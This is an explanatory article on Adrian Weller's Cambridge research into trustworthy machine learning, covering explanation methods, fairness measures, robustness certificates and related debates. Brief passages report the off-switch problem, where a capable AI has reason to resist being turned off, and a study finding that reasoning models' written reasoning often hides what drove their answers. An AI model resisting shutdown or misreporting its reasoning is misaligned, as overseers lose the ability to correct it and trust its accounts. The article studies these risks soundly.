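# Adrian Weller's research on trustworthy machine learning at Cambridge

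## What the research set out to do and who carried it out

Adrian Weller is a Director of Research in machine learning at the University of Cambridge. Since about 2016 he has worked with students and many co-authors on trustworthy machine learning, the study of what an automated system must show before people have good reason to rely on it. The question matters most when a system affects someone who had no say in its use, such as a defendant whose bail decision draws on a computed score. Weller came to the subject from finance and mathematics. He traded for investment banks and hedge funds for many years, according to *In tech we trust*, a University of Cambridge profile from early 2018, and saw computers take over work that people in trading pits used to do by shouting. His doctorate, completed at Columbia University in 2014, was on graphical models, a way of calculating probabilities in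 networks of linked variables.

### What a trained model is

In this field, a model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. To build a model that captions photographs, for example, developers collect many thousands of pictures that people have already captioned. They then run a procedure, called training, that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the program until its captions come close to the human ones. Given a new picture, the trained model produces the caption that best fits the patterns in those numbers, without anyone having defined objects such as a baseball bat for it.

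This causes odd failures. In *Elson Ethics Lecture*, a public talk at St George's Chapel in Windsor, Weller (2018) showed a captioning model that described a baby with a toothbrush as a young boy holding a baseball bat. He guessed that the training pictures contained many bats and few toothbrushes. The same kind of model captioned a plane that had nearly crashed onto a main road as a plane parked at an airport. Researchers had long trained models in the laboratory and assumed that conditions outside would be similar, but often they are not. A good score on test pictures that resemble the training pictures is therefore limited evidence of how a model will perform outside the laboratory.

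### From trust to trustworthiness

In a 2013 talk, *What we don't understand about trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that society should aim to place trust well and refuse it well, rather than simply to have more of it, as people often suggest. This means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular respect. Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust, and lost the money. Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being judged, so either can exist without the other. People may trust a friendly product that does not deserve it, and doctors may leave a sound diagnostic tool unused because they dislike it.

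Weller applied the distinction to software. In the Windsor lecture, he reasoned that trusting something makes people vulnerable to it, so they need some assurance that it will not take advantage of them. Evidence of O'Neill's three qualities provides that assurance about another person. For an AI system, it has to come from what Weller called measures of trustworthiness, which are properties that people can check and should demand before the system is widely used. If developers can supply these, well-founded trust can follow. He also thought it reasonable to hold algorithms to a higher standard than people, because a badly written program can repeat the same error thousands or millions of times, whereas a person's bad judgement does damage once.

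Weller told the audience that an AI tool is never ultimately responsible for anything, and that whoever puts it into service must answer for what it does. When a questioner raised the comparison between learning algorithms and children, he rejected the idea of treating an algorithm as a person because that would let its owner blame the algorithm.

Weller also did not think that engineers should settle the standards alone, because the standards conflict with each other. Pooling everyone's health records could make diagnosis cheaper and perhaps lead to new cures, but it also puts intimate information at risk. Techniques such as differential privacy, which adds measured random noise so that a result reveals little about any one patient, reduce this conflict but do not remove it. Weller thought that society should decide where to strike the balance, and that researchers could help by finding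 out what is technically possible.

Most of this argument is hard to dispute, but the last step is weak. Meeting a standard makes a system more trustworthy, but people will trust it to the right degree only if they can see and understand the evidence, and a measure alone does not ensure that. The comparison between people and software is also incomplete, because no property of a program corresponds neatly to honesty. Transparency covers part of it, and the rest seems to be the responsibility of the people who build the system and report on it, which is perhaps another reason Weller insists that they stay accountable.

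O'Neill's earlier work raises a different difficulty. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, which the Trust & Technology Initiative (2018), a Cambridge research network, reprinted in part, she argued that people need trust because guarantees are incomplete, and that they don't need it where they have proof. Some of the Cambridge work aims to prove narrow properties of a model. On O'Neill's account, such a proof reduces the need for trust rather than building it.

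### The longer term, as Weller saw it in 2018

After the Windsor lecture, the interviewer brought up Stephen Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Weller did not dismiss the concern. He said a machine could be dangerous without being conscious if it was very competent and followed its instructions too literally, like a driverless car that takes "as quickly as possible" to mean going through buildings. He judged that algorithms beyond human control were far off, but that the problem still deserved work.

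He also described the off-switch problem. A sufficiently capable system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from turning it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. One remedy he found promising is to build the system so that it never becomes too confident about what people want. If someone reaches for the switch, the system then treats this as evidence that its estimate of what people want was wrong, and lets them turn it off. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, records in its short profile *Adrian Weller* that he attended its AI safety workshops in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar.

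Weller's own strategy was to work on methods for fairness, transparency and privacy, which people already needed. He expected these methods would probably also help with systems far in the future, though nobody could say much about what those systems would be capable of. The lecture put common-sense reasoning very far off, but language models now do a great deal of it. It is harder to judge whether the methods will carry over. A method for checking a model that sorts loan applications helps with a runaway agent only if it still works on models that are vastly larger and that act over many steps. Weller said this was likely but didn't work through a case.

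### A list that kept changing

The lecture ended with five measures: reliable performance, fairness, appropriate influence, privacy and transparency. Appropriate influence, the least familiar of these, concerned systems that choose news, films and advertisements for people according to what they will click on. Weller feared that small nudges to very many people could shift sales or even elections. Eight months later, Weller (2019) named only fairness, transparency and privacy in *Trustworthy AI*, a talk at Darwin College, Cambridge. In November 2020, he won a Turing AI Fellowship, a government-funded research award, for a programme built on fairness, interpretability and robustness.

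This is weak evidence of any doctrine. The 2019 abstract lists its three measures only as examples, and they happen to match the name of the group on Fairness, Transparency and Privacy that Weller was then leading at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Interpretability, meaning how far a person can understand how a model reaches its results, is closely related to transparency, and robustness is closely related to reliability. Privacy and influence did drop out of the headline. Research on privacy continued, with papers in 2023 and 2024 on proving facts about a model's training while keeping the details confidential. Research on influence mostly faded, apart from occasional work on how news spreads through social media.

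UKRI, the public body that funds much of Britain's research, announced the fellowship on 27 November 2020 as one of fifteen that shared £20 million. The programme was to produce new theory and practical algorithms, and to develop them with practitioners in criminal justice and healthcare to expose conflicts between the three properties. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge machine learning experts announced as Turing AI Fellows* says these settings were chosen because both have high-stakes decisions and clear outcome goals. The goals are clearer in medicine than in the courts, where people disagree about what a good outcome would be.

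Neither announcement gives the amount for each fellow, but an equal split would be about £1.3 million each. The UK Government's list, *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, last updated in February 2025, gives the term as five years but no individual dates. A fellowship that began soon after the announcement would have ended around the end of 2025, but Weller's own page, *Adrian Weller*, dated July 2026, still lists his as current. It also lists him as head of Safe and Ethical AI at the Turing Institute and Programme Director for Trust and Society at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, as does a separate University of Cambridge biography.

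### Two later arrivals, and five themes in all

None of these lists includes uncertainty or teamwork between people and models, yet much of the later research is about them. There were early signs of both in Weller's 2018 project at the Leverhulme Centre. As the Trust & Technology Initiative described it, the project included the idea of a system that detects when conditions have moved outside the range where it is reliable, raises an alert and switches to a fallback.

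Weller's publication list shows when these interests became steady work. A 2017 paper on self-driving cars recommended Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods by which a neural network keeps track of what it does not know. Little else on the subject followed until 2020, when a workshop paper set out a way to explain a model's uncertainty, and 2021 brought a cluster, including one paper with the title *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*. Human-AI teams came to the front in 2022. That year the group published a study of how people use a model's list of possible answers, and Weller helped to organise a workshop on human-machine collaboration at one of the field's main conferences. The research as a whole then falls under five themes:

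- Explanation means giving a particular audience the relevant information about how a model works or why it reached a result. That is also what transparency means here. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate tool produces after the model's training is over.
- Fairness means treating individuals and groups without unjustified disadvantage, under a definition that somebody has to choose. Much of the concern is with sensitive attributes, personal characteristics such as race or sex.
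- Robustness means keeping acceptable behaviour when inputs or conditions change. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a model's output stays within a stated bound for every input in a stated range.
- Uncertainty is how unsure a model is, or should be, about a prediction. A prediction set expresses it as a list of possible answers, built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, say nine times in ten.
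- A human-AI team is a person and a model that contribute to the same decision. Under deferral, one way to divide the work, the model passes a case to the person.

### Who did the work

Machine learning papers usually list the person who did most of the work first and the supervisor last. Weller's name tends to come at or near the end, so "Weller's research" largely means work that students, postdoctoral researchers and outside partners did with him.

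The research began with fairness, in partnership with the computer scientist Krishna Gummadi. Gummadi, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Muhammad Bilal Zafar wrote a paper with Weller on fair decision processes for a symposium in December 2016. The publication list has four full conference papers on fairness from 2018 with Gummadi as a co-author. Miri Zilka did most of the fellowship's work on criminal justice, leading studies of the data that American justice agencies publish and of the algorithmic tools used in the British system. Pingfan Song, a senior research associate in the engineering department, worked on the health applications, specifically medical imaging. Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity (2023) hosted a talk by Song on the subject.

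Umang Bhatt led much of the work on explanation and contributed much to the work on uncertainty and human-AI teams. He did his PhD under Weller, held posts at New York University and the Turing Institute, and is now an assistant professor at Cambridge and a fellow of King's College. Several papers came from Dan Ley, Varun Babbar and Javier Abad Martinez, junior researchers whom Bhatt lists as former members of his group. They went on to doctorates at Harvard, Duke and ETH Zurich respectively. Katie Collins led studies of how people express doubt when they label data for a model, and later of how people and models might work through problems together.

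Matthew Wicker was first author of the main papers on certificates, from 2023 onwards, though Weller's page does not list Wicker as a current or former group member. Juyeon Heo, a PhD student in the group as of July 2026, co-wrote one of those papers and led another on training models using human explanations.

Collins is now at MIT, and Zilka has joined the Cambridge faculty. Of the other former members, Weiyang Liu is at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and Julius von Kügelgen is at ETH Zurich. Vihari Piratla went to Google DeepMind, Valerii Likhosherstov to the driverless-car company Waymo, and Matthew Ashman to the investment firm Citadel.

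A good part of the group's work has little to do with trustworthiness. One long series of papers, many written with Krzysztof Choromanski, concerns random features, which replace an exact comparison between every pair of data points with a randomised estimate that takes less computation. The best-known result is the Performer, a 2021 design that reduces the computation needed for long inputs in the attention step of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Liu and Zeju Qiu worked on orthogonal fine-tuning, which adapts a large trained model to a new task by rotating its internal weights, so that developers have far fewer numbers to train. The share of work outside trustworthiness has recently grown. None of the seven full conference papers that Weller lists for 2026 has fairness, explanation or robustness in its title, although the same page includes a preprint on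 how outsiders might audit the leading AI companies.

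## Explaining a model to the people who need to understand it

### Who needs the explanation, and for what

A rejected loan applicant and the engineer who built the lending model may both ask why the application was rejected, but they need different answers. Weller (2017) sorted transparency by its audience and purpose in *Challenges for Transparency*, a workshop paper later retitled *Transparency: Motivations and Challenges*. A developer wants to know where the system works badly so they can fix it. A user wants to understand the system well enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. A person affected by one decision needs the reasons for it in a form that lets them challenge it. An auditor, such as a regulator investigating a driverless car crash, needs to step through the record in detail and work out who is liable. Researchers call an explanation of a single decision local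 and an explanation of the whole system global.

Local explanations matter most to the people affected by a model's decisions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), which Weller co-wrote, examined whether organisations were providing these explanations. It drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. The company Fiddler Labs led around twenty of the interviews, with data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so people came from about twenty companies and non-profits, and described what their organisations had already tried.

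The explanations went mostly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to find faults before release. Engineers were the audience in five of the eight deployed uses that the paper tabulates, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators were the audience in the other three. None of the eight was meant for the people being decided about, such as borrowers or insured drivers. The most common method scored each input, such as age or income, by its importance to the result. Organisations often calculated these scores with Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, with the inputs as players and the prediction as the winnings. One firm that worked with lenders could produce statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". It hoped to give applicants such explanations eventually but had not done so.

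The interviewees had practical reasons for keeping explanations in-house. One insurance organisation wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was too slow and kept picking out a few anomalous drivers who affected everybody's price. Some explanations risked exposing private data, and others reflected coincidences in the data that an expert would reject. Many organisations had also never decided what purpose the explanations should serve.

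Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanation than the average company. The interviews also predate today's language models. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study of people who build systems from several language models, suggests the purposes still vary. One participant wanted shared code and models so that other developers could reproduce results, which again serves insiders. Participants in heavily regulated work wanted transparency for audits, and several saw it as a way to build trust.

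### A readable model or an explanation added afterwards

Developers can explain a model's decision in two main ways. They can restrict themselves to a model simple enough to read, such as a short list of if-then rules, or train the most accurate model they can and add a post-hoc explanation.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, is a well-known example of the second approach. Their tool, LIME, can explain a prediction by any model. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by blanking out patches of a photograph, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple model to those results, which is meant to hold only for inputs close to the original, and reports the patches that carry the most weight. Such explanations revealed that a system that reliably told wolves from huskies might be relying on snow in the background.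 As Weller noted, such a system is unlikely to do well on new pictures, and its test score does not show this.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that post-hoc explanation is the wrong approach when a decision can seriously harm someone. She gave two main reasons. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, people could use it instead of the model. It can also match the model's outputs while relying on different information. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American data, so a rule about race could reproduce a crime-prediction score quite well even if the score never uses race. A defendant given that rule as an explanation would get a false account of the decision.

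Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or number of arrests. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using more inputs also makes data errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error. Rudin suggested a rule against deploying opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists.

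*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, by the philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgement, and people rely on them anyway. The philosophers cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. They concede that other experiments found the opposite, including one in which people and model together performed worse with explanations than without them.

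The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of data. Rudin's case is strongest for tables of facts about people, where a readable model is often available with little or no loss of accuracy. The radiology result comes from images, where Rudin accepts that readability is harder even to define. Her argument that explanations must be wrong is also weaker than it appears, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "It depends on the snow" leaves out nearly everything about the wolf detector but is still worth knowing. Rudin does seem right about bail decisions, because if three rules are enough, a court has little reason to accept 130 inputs and a guess at how they combine.

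### Concepts as a middle route

Some researchers try to make part of a complex image model readable. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their model first predicts concepts that a person would recognise, such as bone spurs in a knee X-ray, and then predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor can see which concepts led to the prediction, correct one that is wrong and get a new prediction. However, a list of concepts rarely contains everything relevant, so relying on it alone can make the model less accurate.

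Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, tried to remove that cost. Weller was one of the co-authors, though Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and Pietro Barbiero led the work. An ordinary concept bottleneck represents "has white wings" as a single number. A concept embedding model produces two lists of numbers for it, one for the case where the concept is present and one for where it is absent, along with a probability p that it is present. It then mixes the lists:

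mixed list = p × (present list) + (1 − p) × (absent list)

The model joins the mixed lists for all the concepts and passes them to a simple final layer, which chooses the answer. Suppose the model gives white wings a probability of 0.1, but a birdwatcher can see that the wings are white. The birdwatcher sets that probability to 1, and the final layer receives the "present" list in full. Training prepares the model for such corrections by randomly replacing each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time.

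The researchers tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 labelled concepts, and on celebrity faces. The face task had 256 classes defined by eight attributes, but the models received labels for only six of those attributes. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Model | Birds | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 73.4% | 26.8% |
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 67.1% | 24.2% |
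| Bottleneck with concepts as probabilities | 73.0% | 25.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 77.1% | 30.6% |

On both tasks, only the concept embedding model scored higher than the model with no concepts, and the two ordinary bottlenecks scored lower. The new design also tolerated a few mistaken corrections better than the older bottlenecks did, although some older versions gained more from correct ones on the bird task, where the concept list was complete. But the corrections were simulated, with no users taking part, and the paper measures "user trust" by the model's accuracy after them, so it doesn't show whether anyone would understand the model better. Someone also has to label the concepts, which can take as much work as labelling the answers.

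A more basic doubt is whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. Weller had already co-written a paper on this, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using only one concept at a time. They compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept and nothing else. A model that used only the concept should not beat that predictor by much. But when the researchers trained both stages of the model together, its typical errors were 0.44 to 0.50 on the severity scale, against 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictor. Other information about the X-ray must have been getting through, probably because the concept takes only a few values but the model stores it as a number with many decimal places, which can hold extra information.

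Training the two stages separately largely closed the gap. Even then, when the team used post-hoc tools on models trained to identify birds, the "leg colour" concept did not depend on the leg, and "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. This second finding is less certain, because the team suspected that the tools might be unsuitable.

The leak matters more for concept embedding models, which replace the single number for each concept with a list of sixteen in the bird and face tests and train everything together. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that birds of the same species had similar lists for white wings, and presented this as a sign of rich meaning. It also means that the lists carry information about species beyond wing colour, which probably accounts for some of the extra accuracy. Researchers are still working on the problem. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck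 Models* (2025) proposes a variant that adds a component to predict each internal value from its concept alone, which should discourage the model from storing anything else there.

### Whether the explanation is faithful

Weller called an explanation faithful if it conveys a true understanding without hiding important details. He admitted that this is hard to measure. Suppose two tools highlight different parts of a photograph to explain why a model classified it as a beagle, and only one includes the legs. A person's view of what makes a beagle cannot settle which tool is right, because the question is what the model used. Yet Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated expert judgement as the standard, so an explanation that reassures the expert may pass even if it is wrong about the model.

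An explanation can also benefit someone other than the person who reads it. A shop might explain a recommendation so that the customer buys the product, or a company might explain a decision so that a user feels comfortable and stays. Even if the explanation is faithful, the company may have picked it from many because it suits the company's purpose.

Weller used an experiment from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) to show how little content an explanation may need. Researchers asked people at a photocopier if they could go ahead of them. When the researchers gave no reason, 60% agreed. When they gave a real reason, that they were in a rush, 94% agreed. When they gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed.

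Those rates apply only to small favours, a detail Weller's account leaves out. According to Silicon Canals, a news site, when the researcher had more pages to copy than the person waiting, 24% agreed when given no reason, 24% when given the empty one and 42% when given the real one. The experiment involved 120 adults, or about twenty for each combination of reason and size of favour. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a search for replications that turned up a 1985 paper with four studies re-examining the idea.

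The experiment best supports Weller's worry when little is at stake, as when a person decides whether to click on a film. Somebody refused parole is more like the person asked for a big favour, and may well notice that the reason is empty. A 2019 study of software, cited by Hatherley and colleagues, also gives the worry some support. People reported similar trust in a system's outputs whether its explanations were empty or genuine.

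Explanations can also mislead people about fairness. Dimanov, Bhatt, Jamnik and Weller showed in 2020 that a model can be unfair while several explanation methods make it look fair. In a later talk, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Bhatt advised against using explanations to assure fairness. A guarantee that an explanation stays stable under small changes would not show that the explanation is correct, since it could be consistently wrong.

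Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like an explanation of the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether it is. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1, both now well out of date. The rates may be better on problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps, since it can use a hint without writing anything down. Still, someone who audits a decision by reading this text could easily miss what determined it.

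### When more information makes things worse

People often want transparency as a means to something else, such as safety, and Weller warned against confusing the two. If a driverless car passes demanding tests and hardly ever crashes, he thought it might make sense to use it before anyone fully understands it, since it would be better than a transparent car that kills far more people.

Weller also gave an example of Braess's paradox in which accurate information harms everyone who receives it. He took the numbers from a 1991 paper by Frank Kelly. Six cars travel from s to t, through either u or v. The delay on each road grows with x, the number of cars using it. A fifth road runs from u to v, but at first no driver knows about it.

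| Road | Delay | Before the fifth road is known | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| s to u | 10x | 3 cars, 30 | 4 cars, 40 |
| u to t | x + 50 | 3 cars, 53 | 2 cars, 52 |
| s to v | x + 50 | 3 cars, 53 | 2 cars, 52 |
| v to t | 10x | 3 cars, 30 | 4 cars, 40 |
| u to v | x + 10 | unused | 2 cars, 12 |

At first the cars split evenly, and each takes 30 + 53 = 83 units of time. Then everyone learns of the fifth road. A driver who was going through u can now take s to u, u to v and v to t, for 30 + 11 + 40 = 81. That saves the driver 2 units, but it puts a fourth car on the road from v to t and raises the travel time of the three drivers already using that road to 93. One of those three can cut this to 92 by also taking the new route, which puts a fourth car on the road from s to u. Two cars now use each of the three routes. The outer routes take 40 + 52 = 92 and the new one takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92.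 No driver can save time by switching alone, and every trip takes 9 units longer than before.

The same thing can happen when drivers know about the road but not its condition. Suppose roadworks add 30 units of delay to the fifth road half the time. If nobody knows when, everyone avoids it because its average delay is too long, and each trip takes 83 units. If everyone knows, they use it on clear days and those trips take 92, so the average rises to 87.5.

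The paradox depends on the delays Kelly chose, and with different delays an extra road would help. It also depends on drivers slowing each other down. Telling one person why a bank refused them a loan does not delay anyone else, so the paradox is not an argument against giving people the explanations they most need of decisions that affect them. It is more relevant to information that many people act on at once, such as live traffic reports.

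Gaming is more of a worry for loans and sentencing, because people who know the rules can adjust their behaviour to get a better score without changing what the score is supposed to measure. Rudin answered that a score open to gaming is probably a bad one, since whatever improves a credit score ought to make someone a better borrower. A credit score that meets that standard is hard to design. Her argument is easier to accept for the three-rule model from Florida, which uses only age, sex and past offences, because a defendant can do very little to change these by the time of the hearing.

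## Testing fairness and robustness and letting outsiders check

### Choosing a measure of fairness

A model that people can understand may still treat some of them unfairly. The most familiar test of fairness requires equal outcome rates across groups, so a bank that approves 60% of the men who apply for loans should also approve 60% of the women. A common variant requires equal rates only among people who deserve the good outcome, such as defendants who would not reoffend.

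However, a bank can reach equal rates by refusing more men, without approving a single extra woman. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, which Weller co-wrote, proposed two tests that instead ask which decisions each group would prefer. Under preferred treatment, developers may build a separate model for each group, as long as no group would get more good outcomes from another group's model. Under preferred impact, every group must get at least as many good outcomes as it would from a model with equal rates. If B(g, m) is the share of group g that gets the good outcome from model m, the conditions for every group are:

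preferred treatment: B(g, own model) ≥ B(g, any other group's model)

preferred impact: B(g, new model) ≥ B(g, equal-rates model)

The team compared these tests on 20,000 artificial cases, about half of which deserved the good outcome. Models trained purely for accuracy were right 87% of the time, but they gave the good outcome to 16% of one group and 85% of the other. A single model that gave both groups the good outcome at equal rates was right 57% of the time. Accuracy was 76% under preferred impact and 87% under preferred treatment.

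The 87% is less impressive than it looks, because the models that passed the preferred-treatment test still gave the good outcome to 20% of the first group and 84% of the second. They passed because the second group's model would have given the good outcome to only 17% of the first group. A single model for everyone passes automatically, however unequal its results. Separate models also have to use the sensitive attribute, which the law often forbids. Preferred impact is the more useful test. Models that met it were more accurate than models held to equal rates on all three real datasets the team tried, but the gain was large only for records of police stops in New York. Zafar and colleagues accept that equality is sometimes the right goal.

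All these tests compare group averages. As *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) points out, a guarantee for the average member of a group can leave room for blatant unfairness to one person. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, also with Weller, dealt with this by borrowing a measure of income inequality from economics. They give each person a benefit score, b. It is 2 for someone who gets a good outcome they do not deserve, 1 for anyone the model judges correctly, and 0 for someone it wrongly refuses. For n people with average benefit μ, the index with exponent 2 is:

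index = (1 / 2n) × the sum over everyone of [(b / μ)² − 1]

Suppose a bank assesses two groups of four people. The benefits are 2, 1, 1 and 0 in the first group and 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the second. Both groups average 1, so comparing the averages shows no difference between the groups. In the index, the person with 2 adds 2² − 1 = 3, the person with 0 adds −1, and everyone else adds nothing. The result is (3 − 1) / 16 = 0.125.

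The index also splits exactly into unfairness between groups and unfairness within them. The between-group part is the index recalculated with everybody given their group's average. In this example that part is zero, so the whole 0.125 comes from within the first group.

The split matters because reducing one part can increase the other. The team trained models on data about defendants whom COMPAS had scored. It set increasingly strict limits on how much the rate of wrongly labelling defendants likely to reoffend could differ between white and non-white defendants. As that difference shrank, unfairness among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total unfairness also rose over part of the range of limits.

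In the same data, the between-group part was at most about 0.01 when the total reached nearly 0.6. This small share doesn't make discrimination a minor problem, because averaging over a few large groups hides most differences between people. The between-group share grew when the team divided defendants more finely by race, sex and age. There are also legal and historical reasons to care more about a gap between races than about errors that affect people at random.

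Oddly, the index can fall even when accuracy drops sharply. Suppose one applicant in ten deserves a loan and the model cannot tell which. If the bank refuses everyone, it is right 90% of the time and the index is about 0.056. If it lends to everyone, it is right only 10% of the time, but the index is about 0.012. Anyone using the index therefore has to watch accuracy as well.

### Asking people which information is fair to use

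People may also object to the information a model uses, whatever its results. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi, Weller and colleagues asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to base bail decisions on each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. The table shows the answers of the 196 respondents from an online work platform. The other 380, whom a survey firm chose to resemble the American population, ranked the items similarly but agreed with each other less.

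| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
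| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

Majorities judged half of the items unfair, although none of them is a sensitive attribute such as race. In a pilot survey, people most often cited the relevance of the information as the reason for their judgements.

The researchers also asked respondents to rate each item on eight properties, such as whether it is reliable, private or under the defendant's control. One simple formula predicted about 88% of the fairness judgements from these ratings. People mostly seemed to weigh the properties alike but disagree about the facts, especially about what causes what. If so, better evidence could settle some disputes about fairness. But people may pick their facts to suit a verdict they have already reached, and the survey cannot rule that out. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of places. Of the 39 studies of this kind reviewed in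 *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), 23 were done only in the United States.

### Guarantees for a whole range of inputs

Even a slight change to an input can make a model fail. In the best-known demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. A network that had correctly labelled the original then labelled the altered version a gibbon, with almost complete confidence. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. Developers can search for them, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. A certificate proves that there are none within a stated range of changes to the input.

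The simplest way to compute one is to pass the whole range of inputs through the model instead of a single input. Suppose one unit of a network computes max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Then 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the smallest possible value of 2a − b is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are above zero, so the max changes nothing, and the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1 for every input in the range.

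The next layer repeats the calculation with these bounds, and errors start to build up. Suppose it subtracts a from the first result. The true answer is a − b, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. But the method ignores that both quantities depend on the same a, so it combines their extremes and gives a range from −0.1 to 0.7. If a positive number means "approve", every input being checked leads to approval, yet the method cannot certify this. A failed certificate therefore does not show that a model is unsafe. The bounds also tend to loosen as networks grow, and developers usually have to train a network to have tight bounds for the certificates to be useful.

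### Certificates for fairness, explanations and privacy

Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, used this method to check whether a model treats similar people similarly. Two people count as similar if they differ only in a sensitive attribute, or in facts correlated with it. For each person, the method defines a box containing everyone similar to them and bounds how far the model's output can vary inside it. This takes about as much computation as running the model twice. A further step extends the guarantee to populations that differ from the one in the data by up to a set amount.

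The researchers tested networks with two layers of 256 units on American census data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The bound in the table is the most that outputs could vary between similar people, on average, if the population shifted by the set amount, and a bound of 1 provides no guarantee.

| Training method | Income | Employment | Health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove gender from the inputs | 82.0% accurate, bound 1.000 | 80.9%, 0.999 | 72.1%, 1.000 |
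| Penalise variation around each person in the data | 77.1%, 0.130 | 74.3%, 0.178 | 69.9%, 0.288 |
| Also penalise variation under population shifts | 72.5%, 0.042 | 72.4%, 0.067 | 68.1%, 0.071 |

Removing gender gave no useful guarantee, and achieving the strongest guarantees lowered accuracy by between 4 and 9.5 percentage points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use. The guarantee is also an average over the population, so one person could still be treated much worse than someone similar. And people have to decide who counts as similar, so a proof leaves much of the disagreement about fairness unresolved.

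The new method trained a network with 4,096 hidden units in under an hour on a laptop, while an earlier method needed up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors to train one with 32. But Wicker and colleagues say their networks are smaller than those companies may deploy, and today's language models are far larger.

Explanations need protection too, because a tiny change to an input can leave a model's answer the same but completely change the explanation a post-hoc tool produces. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) studied explanations based on the gradient, which measures how much the result would change if each input changed slightly. They passed ranges of values forward through the network and then back through the gradient calculation, which takes about as much computation as running the model four times. This gives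 bounds that contain every explanation someone could produce by altering the input or the model's weights within set limits. If every explanation within the bounds is close enough to the original, no tampering within those limits can succeed.

On six datasets, from financial records to colour medical images, theirs was the only training method that produced certified explanations every time. In a small demonstration, however, the strictest settings reduced the network to a straight-line rule. The guarantee also covers only small changes to the weights, so someone could still disguise a biased model by retraining it.

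*Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, a 2025 paper by Wicker and others on Weller's publication list, applies the same approach to privacy. In this setting, developers add noise to a model's predictions to make them differentially private. Without a good bound on how much any one person's data can affect a prediction, they must assume the worst case and add a lot of noise. A tighter bound lets them add less, which keeps the predictions more useful. Keeping the bound tight is difficult because it must hold throughout training and can loosen at every step.

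### Letting outsiders check

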